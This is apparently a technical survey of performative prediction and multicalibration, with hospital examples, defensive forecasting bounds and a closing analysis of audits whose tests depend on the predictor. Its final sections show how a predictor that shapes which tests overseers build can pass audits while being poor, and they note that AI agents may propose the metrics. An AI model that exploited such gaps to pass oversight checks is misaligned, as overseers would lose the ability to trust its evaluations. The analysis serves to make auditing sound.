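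Suppose the program in the special ward starts at 0.5 and always retrains on all its past outcomes, not just the latest. With one patient per round, its forecasts run 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5. About half the patients recover, so no fixed forecast has a squared error below about 0.25 on the resulting records. Randomising adds little error here, whereas finding one stable model can be much harder. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that, once the map is sensitive enough, finding such a model belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm, even when the loss is well behaved.

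### Forecasting the outcome of each decision

A stable predictor may still lead to poor outcomes. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, narrow the problem so that they can find an optimal predictor without trying every one. They assume outcome performativity, which means that forecasts or decisions affect the outcomes y but not the cases x. For example, a school's forecast that a student may drop out can change whether she graduates, but not her past test scores. This setting excludes loan applicants who alter their files to score better on a bank's model.

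For each patient, Kim and Perdomo's predictor forecasts the chance p(x, a) of recovery under every decision a that the hospital might take, such as ordinary or intensive care. The hospital can then choose the decision with the lowest predicted loss. The loss might count deaths, bed-days or forecasting errors, and the same predictor should work for every loss in a given collection. Kim and Perdomo call it a performative omnipredictor.

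They hold the predictor to two kinds of test. One uses a fixed collection of rival decision rules. For each rival rule h and each loss, the loss that the model predicts under h must match the average loss that would occur if the hospital followed h. The other makes the same comparison for the rules that the model itself recommends. If the predictor passes both kinds up to a tolerance e, then

actual loss of the recommended rule
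≤ its predicted loss + e
≤ predicted loss of h + e
≤ actual loss of h + 2e.

The middle step needs no test, because the recommended rule minimises predicted loss by construction. The recommended rule is therefore performatively optimal among the rules in the collection, to within an error of 2e.

Running these tests requires knowing what would have happened under decisions that the hospital did not make. Kim and Perdomo assume data from a randomised trial, in which each patient receives a decision at random. To estimate the effect of rule h, an analyst can look at the patients whose assigned decision matched the one h would have made. The same trial data can be used for every rule in the collection. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules and losses, though it grows faster with the number of possible decisions.

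Their main example shows how an ordinary model can go wrong even with such data. Put in hospital terms, suppose 80% of the first group recover on treatment A and 20% on treatment B, while the second group has the opposite rates. In a randomised trial, half of each group and half of the patients on each treatment recover. A logistic regression that adds a group effect to a treatment effect therefore finds no effect of either, and forecasts a 0.5 chance of recovery for every patient. But if the hospital gave A to the first group and B to the second, 80% would recover, so the test for that rule shows an error of 0.3.

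Changing the predictor would change the recommended decisions, but the class of tests is still exogenous because the recommendation is a fixed formula that overseers can write down before any predictor exists.

The approach is practical only where randomisation is practical. A hospital could randomly assign reminder calls, but few would randomly assign intensive care. The guarantee can extend to a different mix of patients if the analysts specify the possible shifts in that mix in advance, but not if the predictor causes the shift.

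### Passing tests on self-influenced outcomes

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, doesn't need the trial, but his goal is less ambitious. He asks whether a predictor can pass the tests in a class C on the outcomes that its own forecasts bring about. The requirement is the same as before, except that the distribution of y now depends on the case x and the forecast p. If an ordinary learner corrected its forecasts using old records, the new forecasts would change the outcomes again, and the learner might have to start over.

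Perdomo treats the hospital as the adversary in the online setting. The algorithms he uses keep their errors small even if that adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so their errors also stay small when doctors and patients respond to a forecast.

The procedure runs an online algorithm for n rounds. In round t, the algorithm produces a predictor f_t, the hospital uses it on one new patient, and the algorithm receives the outcome. The hospital keeps all n predictors. For each later patient, it picks one of them at random and issues that predictor's forecast.

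This works because a patient's outcome depends on the forecast and not on which of the n predictors produced it. The final predictor's expected error on a test is therefore the average of the n predictors' expected errors. The algorithm guarantees that the errors on the n recorded outcomes add up to at most Regret(n) in absolute value. Recorded and expected errors differ by chance, but the differences average zero given everything that came before, so over many rounds they largely cancel. Perdomo concludes that, with probability at least 1 - d, every test in C satisfies

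|E[c(x, p)(y - p)]| ≤ Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/d))/n).

Here |C| is the number of tests. The bound does not depend on how strongly outcomes respond to forecasts, and it holds even if that response is discontinuous. A predictor that influences its own outcomes can therefore still pass the tests.

With 100 tests, 100,000 patients, d = 0.05 and an algorithm with regret √(n|C|), the first term is √(100/100,000), or 0.032. The second is 4√((4.61 + 3.00)/100,000), or 0.035. The total is about 0.07.

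That is a weak guarantee for small groups, because the predictor would still pass if its forecasts were 0.6 too high for a tenth of the patients. To reduce the bound to 0.01, the hospital would need about 4.4 million patients. With 10,000 tests and the original 100,000 patients, the bound rises to 0.36. Classes with more structure have smaller bounds. For linear tests, Perdomo gives a first term of √(2/n), which is 0.004 here however many tests the class contains. These figures are worst cases, and the actual errors may be much smaller.

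The regret of √(n|C|) comes from the K29 algorithm, which requires every test to vary continuously with the forecast. Continuity lets a predictor pass even in the special ward, where every forecast is off by at least 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 is too low there and a forecast slightly above it is too high, but a continuous test gives the two errors nearly equal weight, so they cancel.

Passing the right class also implies stability. For any rival h, the squared errors on the outcomes that f brings about satisfy

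E[(y - h(x))²] - E[(y - p)²] = E[(p - h(x))²] + 2E[(p - h(x))(y - p)].

The first term on the right is never negative. The second term has the form of a test, with p - h(x) as the weight. Suppose the class contains the test p - 1/2 and, for every rival h in some collection, the test h(x) - 1/2. If f passes these tests with tolerance e, the second term is at least -4e, so no rival in the collection can beat f by more than 4e on those outcomes. Perdomo uses outcome indistinguishability to prove the same result for outcomes of 0 or 1. His bound is 2e instead of 4e because he halves the squared error.

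### Passing with nearly the worst possible error

If a predictor has pushed the real outcomes towards its forecasts, those outcomes match ones simulated from the forecasts. Perdomo observes that someone who saw only the data might conclude that the predictor was very good and had no influence on the outcomes.

He constructs a case where it is very bad. There are no patient files, so the forecast is the only input to a test. The chance of the outcome is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p - 0.01 if it is above 0.5. Forecasts are therefore nearly self-fulfilling, but each is off by 0.01.

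Now let the predictor forecast 0.5 half the time and 0.5 + s the other half, where s is tiny. The errors are +0.01 and -0.01, so the average for a test c is

0.005 × [c(0.5) - c(0.5 + s)].

For any continuous test, this approaches zero as s shrinks. But the outcomes are close to coin flips, and the forecasts don't distinguish the patients who recover from those who don't.

| Forecast | Outcome rate that follows | Error on the constant test | Mean squared error |
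|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 or just above, with equal chance | About 0.5 | 0 | About 0.25 |
| Always 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The predictor with no error on the constant test has 25 times the squared error of the other two, and no constant forecast does noticeably worse. Perdomo notes that Miller and colleagues had already found in 2021 that stable models can have the highest possible loss. His example shows that a rich class of tests doesn't rule this out.

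Perdomo states the result for all continuous tests at once, but his proof shrinks s for one test at a time. However small s is, some steep continuous test falls from +1 at 0.5 to -1 at 0.5 + s and gives an error of 0.01. The result does hold for a class of tests with limited steepness. If no test in the class changes by more than K per unit of forecast, the largest error is at most 0.005Ks, which the predictor can make as small as needed by moving its two forecasts closer together.

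Adding steeper tests wouldn't solve the problem. A test that jumps from +1 to -1 just above 0.5 measures an error of exactly 0.01 for every predictor, because every forecast in this world is off by 0.01 in the direction the test counts as positive. Every predictor therefore fails this test if the tolerance is below 0.01 and passes every test if the tolerance is 0.01 or more, including a predictor that always forecasts 0.3. Either way, the results don't help the hospital choose a forecast.

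Squared error is not enough for choosing a forecast either. Forecasts of 0 and 1 tie at 0.01, but 1% of patients recover under the first and 99% under the second. A hospital that wants more recoveries needs a loss that falls when patients recover, such as 1 - y, and it needs to know the recovery rate each forecast would lead to. If it ran a trial announcing 0, 0.5 or 1 at random, it would observe recovery rates of 1%, 51% and 99%, and Kim and Perdomo's method would then pick 1. An algorithm that only has to pass tests can keep its forecasts near 0.5, where its errors cancel, and never produce data on the recovery rate under a forecast of 1.

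The example is artificial, because few forecasts move outcomes almost one for one. With the special ward, forecasts close to 0.5 also pass the continuous tests, but there they are optimal. So a predictor that passes can have the best squared error or nearly the worst, depending on how people respond. Farina and Perdomo say it is still an open question which kinds of response would make stable predictors optimal.

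### Where the fixed class enters

In all these results, the test class C must stay fixed, even though the distribution D(f) may change with the predictor. Kim and Perdomo choose the losses and rival rules before learning starts. Perdomo's procedure requires what he calls a "pre-specified collection" of tests. K29 uses the tests in C to compute every forecast, choosing each forecast so that the errors on those tests don't build up. The term log|C| accounts for the chance that random variation in the outcomes skews the result on at least one test.

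Suppose the reviewers think of a new test after round n. If it is a weighted sum of tests already in C, and the absolute values of the weights add up to w, its error is at most w times the old bound. The hospital could then keep its predictor and accept a looser guarantee. But if the new test is the first to single out patients who live alone, it may not be a weighted sum of the old ones, in which case Perdomo's bound puts no limit on its error.

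## Does the guarantee hold when tests are chosen in response to the predictor?

Perdomo's bound does not cover a test that nobody had listed when learning began. But overseers often respond to a predictor only by choosing which tests to run from a fixed list. The test pool U then stays the same, and only the test-building rule B's selection from it depends on the predictor.

A guarantee for all of U covers any choice of tests from U, whether the reviewers picked them at random, on a hunch, or from suggestions generated by the program.

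Reviewers who estimate the errors from records also need a margin for chance, which grows with the number of tests in the pool. Suppose the program is fixed and 10,000 new patients arrive. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to differ from its expected value, gives a margin at 95% confidence of 0.027 for one test chosen beforehand, 0.046 for a thousand tests at once, and 0.059 for a million. The reviewers can therefore report only the worst result of the thousand tests and still trust it to within 0.046.

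The harder part is showing that the predictor passes the whole pool. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) analyses procedures that, like that of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, correct a predictor until a search finds no failed test. The paper distinguishes the class that the auditor searches from the class for which the finished predictor is multicalibrated. Earlier work often treated these two classes as the same. Each search may depend on the current predictor, and the stopping rule implicitly determines which class the finished predictor passes. A search that finds no failed test therefore shows that the predictor passes some class of tests, but that class may be smaller than U.

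### Tests that follow the forecast

In ordinary calibration, the patients a test covers already depend on the predictor. The test that equals 1 when the forecast is 0.6 is a fixed function, but it covers only patients who receive that forecast. Recall the two programs from the first example, where 70% of one group and 30% of the other recover. If the program forecasts 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, this test covers the first group. If the program forecasts 0.5 for everyone, it covers nobody. The guarantee still holds because the class has a test for every forecast value, so a different test covers any patient whose forecast changes.

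Correcting a predictor also moves patients between these tests. Zalouk, Marx and colleagues point out in *Multivariate Calibration is Performative* that recalibration changes the statistics people use to assess calibration. They study forecasts of several quantities at once and show that two trivial forecasters can satisfy any notion of calibration for such forecasts.

Calibration also lets an auditor use a different test at each forecast value. If the pool holds only the constant test and its negative, c = -1, the program that forecasts 0.6 and 0.4 passes both. But it fails, with an error of 0.1, if the auditor applies the constant test at 0.6 and its negative at 0.4.

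A guarantee for U covers such combinations only if U contains them. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) proves some multicalibration theorems in which the same distinguisher applies at every forecast value and others in which the distinguisher may depend on the value.

### Tests that query the predictor or read its code

A test of the form c(x, p) uses only the forecast for the patient being tested. Overseers with more access can respond to the predictor in more detail. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access for the medical board that must tell real files from simulated ones. In the table, s is the circuit size of the board's test, q is the number of times it may query the predictor, and e is the tolerance.

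| Access | What the board can use | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | The patient's file and outcome | About s/e² |
| Sample | Also the forecast for that patient | About s/e² |
| Oracle | Also forecasts for any other patients it asks about | About s · q^(k/e²), for some constant k |
| Code | Also the program itself | Not polynomial in s and 1/e in general |

With no access to forecasts, the requirement amounts to multiaccuracy, which checks the average forecast within each group but not calibration. With sample access, it amounts to multicalibration. With oracle access, the board could change the postcode on a patient's file, ask for a new forecast, and use the difference between the forecasts as the weight c. This would test whether the program's errors are related to its sensitivity to postcodes.

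Oracle access makes the predictor much larger than sample access does, because calls to earlier versions are nested. The procedure builds the predictor through roughly 1/e² corrections, each of which includes a copy of a test. If that test queries the predictor q times, running the latest version means running the previous one q times, and each of those runs the version before it q times. With e = 0.1 and q = 2, ignoring constants, the predictor is about 100 times the size of a test under sample access and 2^100 (about 10^30) times the size under oracle access.

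Dwork and colleagues prove that some of this growth is unavoidable. Under plausible assumptions about which problems are computationally hard, the predictor's size cannot in general be polynomial in s and 1/e for either oracle or code access. They therefore argue that auditors of risk scores should have the right to query the program as well as see its past forecasts, because a program of modest size can pass every test on past forecasts and still fail once auditors can query it.

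Code access also covers some rules for building tests. Suppose a rule B takes only the predictor as input and returns one test. A single code-access test can read the predictor's program, run B on it, and apply the resulting test to the patient's file. This code-access test is fixed even though B's choice varies, so a predictor that satisfies outcome indistinguishability for it passes whatever test B builds in response. This step is an inference from the definitions of Dwork and colleagues, not one of their theorems. The developer has to know B in advance, and the predictor may have to be enormous.

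### When the choice changes from round to round

So far, the reviewers have picked their tests once and applied each one to every patient. In the online setting, they can switch tests as patients arrive, so a guarantee for every test in the pool is no longer enough.

Suppose the program forecasts 0.5 for each of 1,000 patients, and the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. The pool contains the constant test and a zero test, which always equals 0. The errors on each test add up to 0, so the program passes both. But if the reviewers use the constant test in odd rounds and the zero test in even rounds, they count 500 errors of +0.5, which add up to 250, or 0.25 per round.

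The reviewers can pick exactly the odd rounds without knowing the pattern beforehand if they test the first patient and then each patient who follows one who did not recover. This rule uses only the history h. Each round's test comes from U, but the sequence of tests is not a member of U, so the guarantee has to cover the rule as well as the tests it can return.

A forecaster can even pass the constant test while getting every forecast wrong. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) derives a method for that test alone. The method forecasts 0 for the first case and then repeats the previous outcome. Its average signed error over T rounds is at most 1/T, whatever the outcomes. When the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, it forecasts 0, 1, 0, 1.

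### Answering a test announced in advance

Defensive forecasting, the approach behind the K29 algorithm, can also handle tests that change. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018; first version 2005) describes it as a betting game. A ticket costs p and pays 1 if the patient recovers. In round t, a sceptic announces a function c_t(p), the number of tickets they will buy at each price p, where a negative number means selling. The forecaster then names the price p_t, and the outcome y_t follows. The sceptic gains c_t(p_t)(y_t - p_t), which is the same product as in a test.

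If c_t is continuous, the forecaster can always keep the sceptic from gaining. The forecaster names 1 if the sceptic would buy at every price, and 0 if the sceptic would sell at every price. Otherwise, the sceptic does nothing at some price, and the forecaster names that price.

This prevents the sceptic from gaining but not from losing, and a large loss also means that the forecasts are systematically wrong. If the sceptic always buys one ticket, the forecaster could announce 1 forever, however few patients recover. K29 controls the error in both directions by keeping a running total. It is named after a result Kolmogorov proved in 1929.

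Here is the argument for one announced test per round, with values between -1 and 1. Let M be the sum of c(p)(y - p) over all earlier rounds. After round t, the square of the new sum is

(M + c_t(p_t)(y_t - p_t))² = M² + 2M c_t(p_t)(y_t - p_t) + [c_t(p_t)(y_t - p_t)]².

The last term is at most 1. The forecaster can choose p_t so that the middle term is never positive:

- If M c_t(1) ≥ 0, it forecasts 1. Since y_t - 1 is never positive, neither is the middle term.
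- Otherwise, if M c_t(0) ≤ 0, it forecasts 0. Since y_t is never negative, the middle term is again not positive.
- Otherwise M c_t(p) is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1. Because c_t is continuous, there is a p in between where it equals zero, and the forecaster can find it by repeatedly halving the interval.

The square therefore grows by at most 1 per round, and after T rounds the sum is at most √T in absolute value. For T = 10,000, the bound is 100, or an average of 0.01 per round.

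Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* (2018). It holds for every sequence of cases, including one in which each case depends on everything that has happened so far. It also puts no restriction on what a case x may contain, so we can include the history and the announced test in x. A test that changes from round to round then becomes a fixed function of the enlarged case, and the bound applies to it. The application to test-building rules is our own derivation from their theorem.

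The forecaster doesn't need to know how the reviewers chose the test, as long as they announce it before the forecast. The bound also holds if someone picks the outcome after seeing the forecast, so Perdomo could use K29 for outcomes that depend on the forecasts.

One weakness is that errors on different tests can cancel. Suppose the reviewers announce test A in odd rounds and test B in even rounds, each test equals 1 whenever they announce it, and the outcomes again alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. By the three steps above, the forecaster gets the first round right and every later one wrong. Over 10,000 rounds, the errors on A add up to +4,999 and the errors on B to -5,000, so the combined sum is -1, well within the bound of 100.

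The forecaster can fix this by keeping a separate running total for each test and, in each round, using the total for the test the reviewers have announced. By the same algebra, the errors on a test they announce n times add up to at most √n in absolute value. In the example, the forecaster then makes one mistake, in round 2. A test the reviewers announce 400 times has an average error of at most 20/400 = 0.05 over those rounds, however many other tests they use.

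### Preparing for several rules at once

Reviewers may prefer not to announce their tests, because a forecaster with access to today's test can choose a forecast to which the test gives no weight, and the reviewers then learn little from the result. Even if the forecaster has only the information that the reviewers follow one of m rules, it can prepare for all of them.

In each round, it works out the tests c_1, ..., c_m that the m rules would return, given the history. It keeps a running total M_i for each rule, and applies the same three steps to

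M_1 c_1(p) + M_2 c_2(p) + ... + M_m c_m(p)

in place of M c_t(p). The sum of the squares of the m totals then grows by at most m per round, because each rule contributes a squared term of at most 1. After T rounds, the total for each rule separately is at most √(mT). With T = 10,000 and m = 25, that is 500, or 0.05 per round. This is five times the bound for a single announced test, but it applies to every one of the 25 rules, including whichever one the reviewers actually follow. Errors under one rule cannot cancel errors under another, though errors on the different tests that one rule returns still can.

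With 2,500 rules, the bound would be 0.5 per round, which is nearly useless. For rules that only decide whether to test a patient, the online algorithm of Gupta and colleagues does better because its error grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Ignoring constants, its error for 2,500 rules would be about 0.03. Its guarantee also holds for any sequence of cases, so the history can be included in x in the same way.

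Forecasts produced this way can look ordinary. Vovk and colleagues ran K29, with tests spread over the whole range of forecasts, on 1,000 simulated fair coin flips. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which essentially forecasts the frequency so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly after the zeros began. They rose again after the ones began, but stayed near 0.5 for a while.

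These bounds hold under three conditions. The tests must be bounded, and if their values ran from -10 to 10 instead of from -1 to 1, every bound would be ten times as large. The forecaster must know either the announced test or the list of rules. Finally, both bounds cover only tests that some rule builds.

The tests must also be continuous in p. A reviewer who checks every patient with a forecast above 0.8 is using a test that jumps at 0.8. Jumps matter in the special ward, where patients recover exactly when their forecast is 0.5 or less, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5. If one test covers forecasts up to 0.5 and another covers those above, the errors on at least one of them must add up to 2,500 or more over 10,000 rounds, whatever the forecaster does. By comparison, √(2 × 10,000) is about 141.

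K29 still passes continuous tests there, because its forecasts approach 0.5. Vovk and colleagues note that an observer who can measure forecasts only to finite precision would not detect the problem either. A ramp is often enough for reviewers, such as a test that rises from 0 at a forecast of 0.79 to 1 at 0.81.

### Why many published rates are slower

Much of the literature on online multicalibration reports a total error over T rounds that grows like T^(2/3) rather than √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an average error of 0.01 then takes a million rounds instead of 10,000.

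The slower rate applies to a stricter measure of error. For each test, K29 bounds the absolute value of one sum. The stricter measure totals the errors at each forecast value, then adds up the absolute values of those totals. As with expected calibration error, this is equivalent to letting an auditor choose +1 or -1 for each forecast value, in this case after seeing every outcome. Errors at 0.60 and 0.61 can no longer cancel, and the test class contains every pattern of signs, even those that change abruptly between nearby values.

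*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* explains where the exponent comes from. Suppose a forecaster knows the true chance of each outcome and rounds it to one of m values. Rounding adds an error of up to 1/m per round, or T/m over T rounds. Each value is used about T/m times, so chance adds an error of about √(T/m) at each value, or √(mT) across all m values. A larger m reduces the rounding error but increases the error from chance. The two are equal when m = T^(1/3), where each is T^(2/3). With a million rounds and 100 forecast values, each is 10,000.

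The matching lower bound holds even when outcomes do not depend on the forecasts. In the hard case, each file states the true chance of recovery, which cycles through a grid of values between 1/4 and 3/4. If the forecaster often strays from the stated chance to try to cancel its errors, it fails either the test for forecasts well above the truth or the test for forecasts well below it. If it stays close, noise builds up on the test for forecasts near the truth.

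For tests that depend only on the case and not on the forecast, the paper proves nearly the same lower bound, but the proof needs a number of groups that grows like the cube of log T. With a few fixed groups, a forecaster can avoid the bound by running a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups. This also works for rules that depend on the history, because the forecaster can tell which groups are active before it makes the forecast. However, three rules would need 8 copies of the algorithm and twenty-five would need more than 33 million, which is too many to be useful with 10,000 patients.

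Real sequences may be much easier than the worst case. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that adjusts to the difficulty of the sequence without taking that difficulty as an input. It starts with a single interval from 0 to 1 and forecasts the midpoint. It splits an interval in two only when it has used that interval so often that rounding has become the main source of error.

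Without groups, the algorithm's total error over T rounds grows like √T if the outcome rate never changes, and like √(JT) if the outcome rate stays constant within each of J stretches. For a million rounds and nine stretches, the total error is about 3,000, compared with 10,000 in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithms. With groups, how fast the error grows depends on how well a simple score can predict the outcomes and on whether the groups can represent the score's thresholds. The algorithm handles only a finite list of groups, which can depend on the case but not on the current forecast.

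Huang and colleagues also assume that the outcome may depend on the probabilities from which the algorithm draws its forecast, but not on the forecast it draws. A hospital would often violate this assumption, because doctors read the forecast before they treat the patient. In the special ward, all the errors at any one forecast value have the same sign and are at least 0.5 in size, so the stricter measure is at least T/2 for every forecaster, including those that randomise. K29's √T bound for continuous tests still holds there. When forecasts influence outcomes, whether any guarantee is possible can therefore depend on which of the two measures is used.

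The stricter measure is also much harder to control with more than two possible outcomes. In *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026), Huang and colleagues give a worst-case total error of about T^(n/(n+1)) for n possible outcomes. With two outcomes, this is T^(2/3) again. With eleven, it is T^(11/12), and reaching an average error of 0.1 would take about 10^12 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their new algorithm does better if the outcome probabilities vary in only a few directions. For example, if each round's probabilities are a mixture of two fixed distributions, the total error for a fixed number of outcomes again grows like T^(2/3), even if the mixture keeps changing.

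### Infinitely many tests

Under the measure that K29 uses, a class of tests can be infinite and still keep the √T rate. Farina and Perdomo (2026) achieve this in *Defensive Generation* for outcomes with many possible values and for outcomes made up of several numbers. Earlier algorithms of this kind either handled only yes-or-no outcomes or had to go through the tests one by one. The tests come from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a collection of functions where each function has a size called its norm. The error on a test is at most proportional to its norm times √T, however many tests there are.

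In one of their examples, a model forecasts the next token, or piece of text, and the case x is all the text before it, so x again includes the history. The tests are all the linear functions of a fixed numerical summary of that text. If the test's weights and the summary both have length at most 1, the average error after T tokens is at most 4/√T, which is 0.04 for 10,000 tokens.

The same idea covers infinitely many test-building rules. Suppose the reviewers' decisions depend on 20 features of the history, such as last week's recovery rate, each scaled to lie between -1 and 1. By the argument for m rules, the errors on each feature add up to at most √(20T), and so do the errors for any weighted combination of the features whose squared weights add up to 1. For T = 10,000, this bound is about 447, or 0.045 per round.

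In infinite classes, the guarantee is weaker for tests with larger norms, and in the class Vovk and colleagues use, steeper tests have larger norms. For a test that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 around some forecast, over a distance w on each side, their formula implies that the errors over T rounds add up to at most about √(T/w). With 10,000 rounds and w = 0.01, the bound is 1,000, so it is informative only if more than 1,000 forecasts fall within 0.01 of that forecast. With w = 0.0001, the bound is 10,000, which even a forecaster that was completely wrong in every round would satisfy.

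## What is lost when the predictor changes which tests exist?

If a predictor passes every test in the pool, it doesn't matter which ones the overseers run. But few developers can train a predictor against every test its overseers might think of. More often, overseers watch a predictor at work, build some tests, and check the predictor against those, so different predictors face different tests. This could happen on a large scale in the later stage of automated research that Bowkis and colleagues describe, where AI agents propose the research directions and invent the metrics.

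B(f) is the test class that overseers build after seeing predictor f at work. Earlier, the test-building rule B took the whole history as input, but here only the predictor varies and the rest of the history is fixed.

### Self-consistent pairs

A predictor f and a test class C form a self-consistent pair if f passes C, up to the tolerance e, and C = B(f), meaning that overseers who see f build exactly the tests in C. The term is new here. At such a pair, the developer has no failure to fix and nothing prompts the overseers to build another test, so the process can stop.

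A performatively stable predictor does best on the data it brings about, much as a predictor in a self-consistent pair passes the tests it brings about. Neither condition depends on what would happen if a different predictor were used. But this is only an analogy, because stability compares a predictor with others on the same data, whereas passing a test involves no such comparison.

If the data don't respond to the forecasts, a self-consistent pair of predictor and tests always exists, because the true probabilities pass every test of the form c(x, p), including whichever ones the overseers build for them. In the special ward, where patients recover exactly when their forecast is 0.5 or less, no single forecast is stable. But poor predictors can form self-consistent pairs too. In the extreme case, the overseers build no tests for some predictor, so it passes no matter what it forecasts.

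### Why a small improvement can fail

In the earlier hospital example, the reviewers build the two group tests only if the program gives the groups different forecasts. The recovery rates are again 70% and 30%, and the tolerance is 0.02.

Suppose a program forecasts 0.5 + d for the first group and 0.5 - d for the second. Its mean squared error is 0.21 + (0.2 - d)². If d is above 0, the reviewers build the group tests, and each shows an error of 0.5 × |0.2 - d|. If d is 0, they run only the constant test, which shows no error.

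| Forecasts for the two groups | Tests the reviewers build | Largest error found | Verdict | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | Constant | 0 | Pass | 0.25 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | Constant and both groups | 0.095 | Fail | 0.246 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | Constant and both groups | 0.05 | Fail | 0.22 |
| 0.66 and 0.34 | Constant and both groups | 0.02 | Pass | 0.212 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | Constant and both groups | 0 | Pass | 0.21 |

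The worst and best programs in the table both pass with an error of 0. The program at 0.6 and 0.4 again fails tests that the constant program never faces.

The smallest improvement produces the largest measured error. If a developer moves the constant forecasts of 0.5 by 0.01 in the right direction, the measured error jumps from 0 to 0.095. To pass again, the program has to raise some forecasts to at least 0.66 and lower the others to at most 0.34, which is most of the way to the truth. A developer who makes small changes and keeps only the versions that pass will therefore never leave 0.5.

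A pass therefore no longer shows which of two predictors is better, because either can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to their relative accuracy. Plain calibration, a fixed class of tests, also misranks these programs, but the reviewers can fix that by adding the group tests. When the predictor shapes the class, the group tests are already in the pool, but they still aren't applied to the constant program.

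Guarantees about rivals are also lost. For passing to imply stability, Perdomo needs the class to contain the test h(x) - 1/2 for each rival h. If the rival is the program that forecasts 0.7 and 0.3, this test equals 0.2 on the first group and -0.2 on the second. It gives an error of 0.04 for the constant program, which would therefore fail at a tolerance of 0.02. The reviewers never build this test, so they pass the constant program even though its squared error is 0.04 higher than the rival's on the same patients.

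### A yardstick the predictor can't move

To compare predictors that faced different tests, we need a set of tests that doesn't depend on any of them. Let the reference class R be a fixed set of tests that the overseers would want passed, and let L(f, C) again be the largest error that any test in C finds in f. The shortfall of f against R is

L(f, R) - L(f, B(f)),

or zero if this is negative. It is the part of the error on R that the overseers' own tests failed to reveal. If f passes its own tests at tolerance e, its error on every test in R is at most e plus the shortfall.

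Let R contain the constant test and both group tests. The constant program then has a shortfall of 0.1, and every other program in the table has a shortfall of 0. Adding the shortfall to the measured error gives 0.1 for the constant program and 0.05 for the program at 0.6 and 0.4, which ranks them correctly. In general, ranking two predictors by measured error can give the wrong order only if their shortfalls differ by more than their measured errors do.

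The overseers should use R as their test class if they can. But R may include tests that take too many resources to run on every version, or that need records nobody has collected yet. The overseers can still use R as a standard for an occasional thorough audit, or for reasoning about what a pass leaves unsettled. They have to choose R without the predictor's help, or R will have the same gaps as the tests they compare against it.

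Overseers can sometimes put an upper bound on the shortfall without seeing any outcomes. Suppose R contains a test for patients who live alone, who make up 10% of the total. The reviewers lack this test but have one for patients over 80 who live alone, who make up 6%. The two tests differ on only 4% of patients, and no forecast can be off by more than 1, so the error on the test in R is at most 0.04 more than the error on the reviewers' test. The reviewers can calculate this bound from the patients' files alone. If they had no related test, the bound would be 0.1.

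### How many tests can a predictor fail?

So far the overseers have built new tests for each predictor. Suppose instead that they keep every test, and that the developer corrects every failure larger than e. Each correction then lowers the mean squared error by at least e², so failures larger than e must eventually stop.

To prove this, let c be a test that finds an average error of a = E[c(x, p)(y - p)], where a is above e or below -e. The developer replaces each forecast p with p + a·c(x, p), and moves any result below 0 up to 0 and any result above 1 down to 1. Before that last adjustment, the new squared error is

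E[(y - p - a·c(x, p))²] = E[(y - p)²] - 2a·E[c(x, p)(y - p)] + a²·E[c(x, p)²].

The middle term equals -2a². The last term is at most a², because the test's values lie between -1 and 1. The squared error therefore falls by at least a², which is more than e². The adjustment at the ends cannot increase the error, since every outcome is 0 or 1.

A predictor that starts at 0.5 for everyone has a squared error of 0.25, and squared error can't go below 0. So it can fail at most 0.25/e² times, or 100 times at e = 0.05.

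Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a similar argument, with different constants, to show that their procedure stops. Their version is better for small groups because it shifts a group's forecasts by the whole gap. Suppose the smallest group is 2% of patients and the reviewers tolerate an error of 0.1 within it. In the averaged form, that tolerance becomes 0.002, which allows up to 62,500 failures. Shifting by the whole gap lowers the squared error by at least 0.02 × 0.1² = 0.0002 each time, which allows only 1,250.

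The limit includes repeated failures of the same test. In an example with all three tests in the class and a tolerance of 0.02, the program starts by forecasting 0.5 for both groups. Correcting the error on the first group changes the forecasts to 0.6 and 0.5. The constant test, which passed before, now fails by 0.05, and reviewers who had dropped it would have missed the failure. If the developer keeps correcting whichever test fails by the most, the program passes all three after six corrections, with forecasts of 0.675 and 0.325. The general limit at this tolerance is 625.

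Keeping old tests also makes the result depend on the order in which the hospital tries the programs. If it first tries the program at 0.6 and 0.4, the reviewers build the group tests, and the constant program later fails them by 0.1. If it tries the constant program first, the reviewers have no reason to build the group tests, and the search ends there. The hospital can at least rerun all the accumulated tests on every candidate before choosing one, so that each is judged by the same test class.

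### It doesn't matter who proposes the tests

The proof holds wherever the test came from. The reviewers may pick it after studying the current forecasts, a rival company may submit it, or the predictor itself may have suggested it. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) contains a similar result for forecasts over k possible outcomes. An auditor who finds a fault may return a test from outside the class being checked. The final corrected predictor still passes the tests in that class, and its squared loss does not increase. The number of calls to the auditor is at most proportional to k/b², where b is the size of error the auditor is guaranteed to find.

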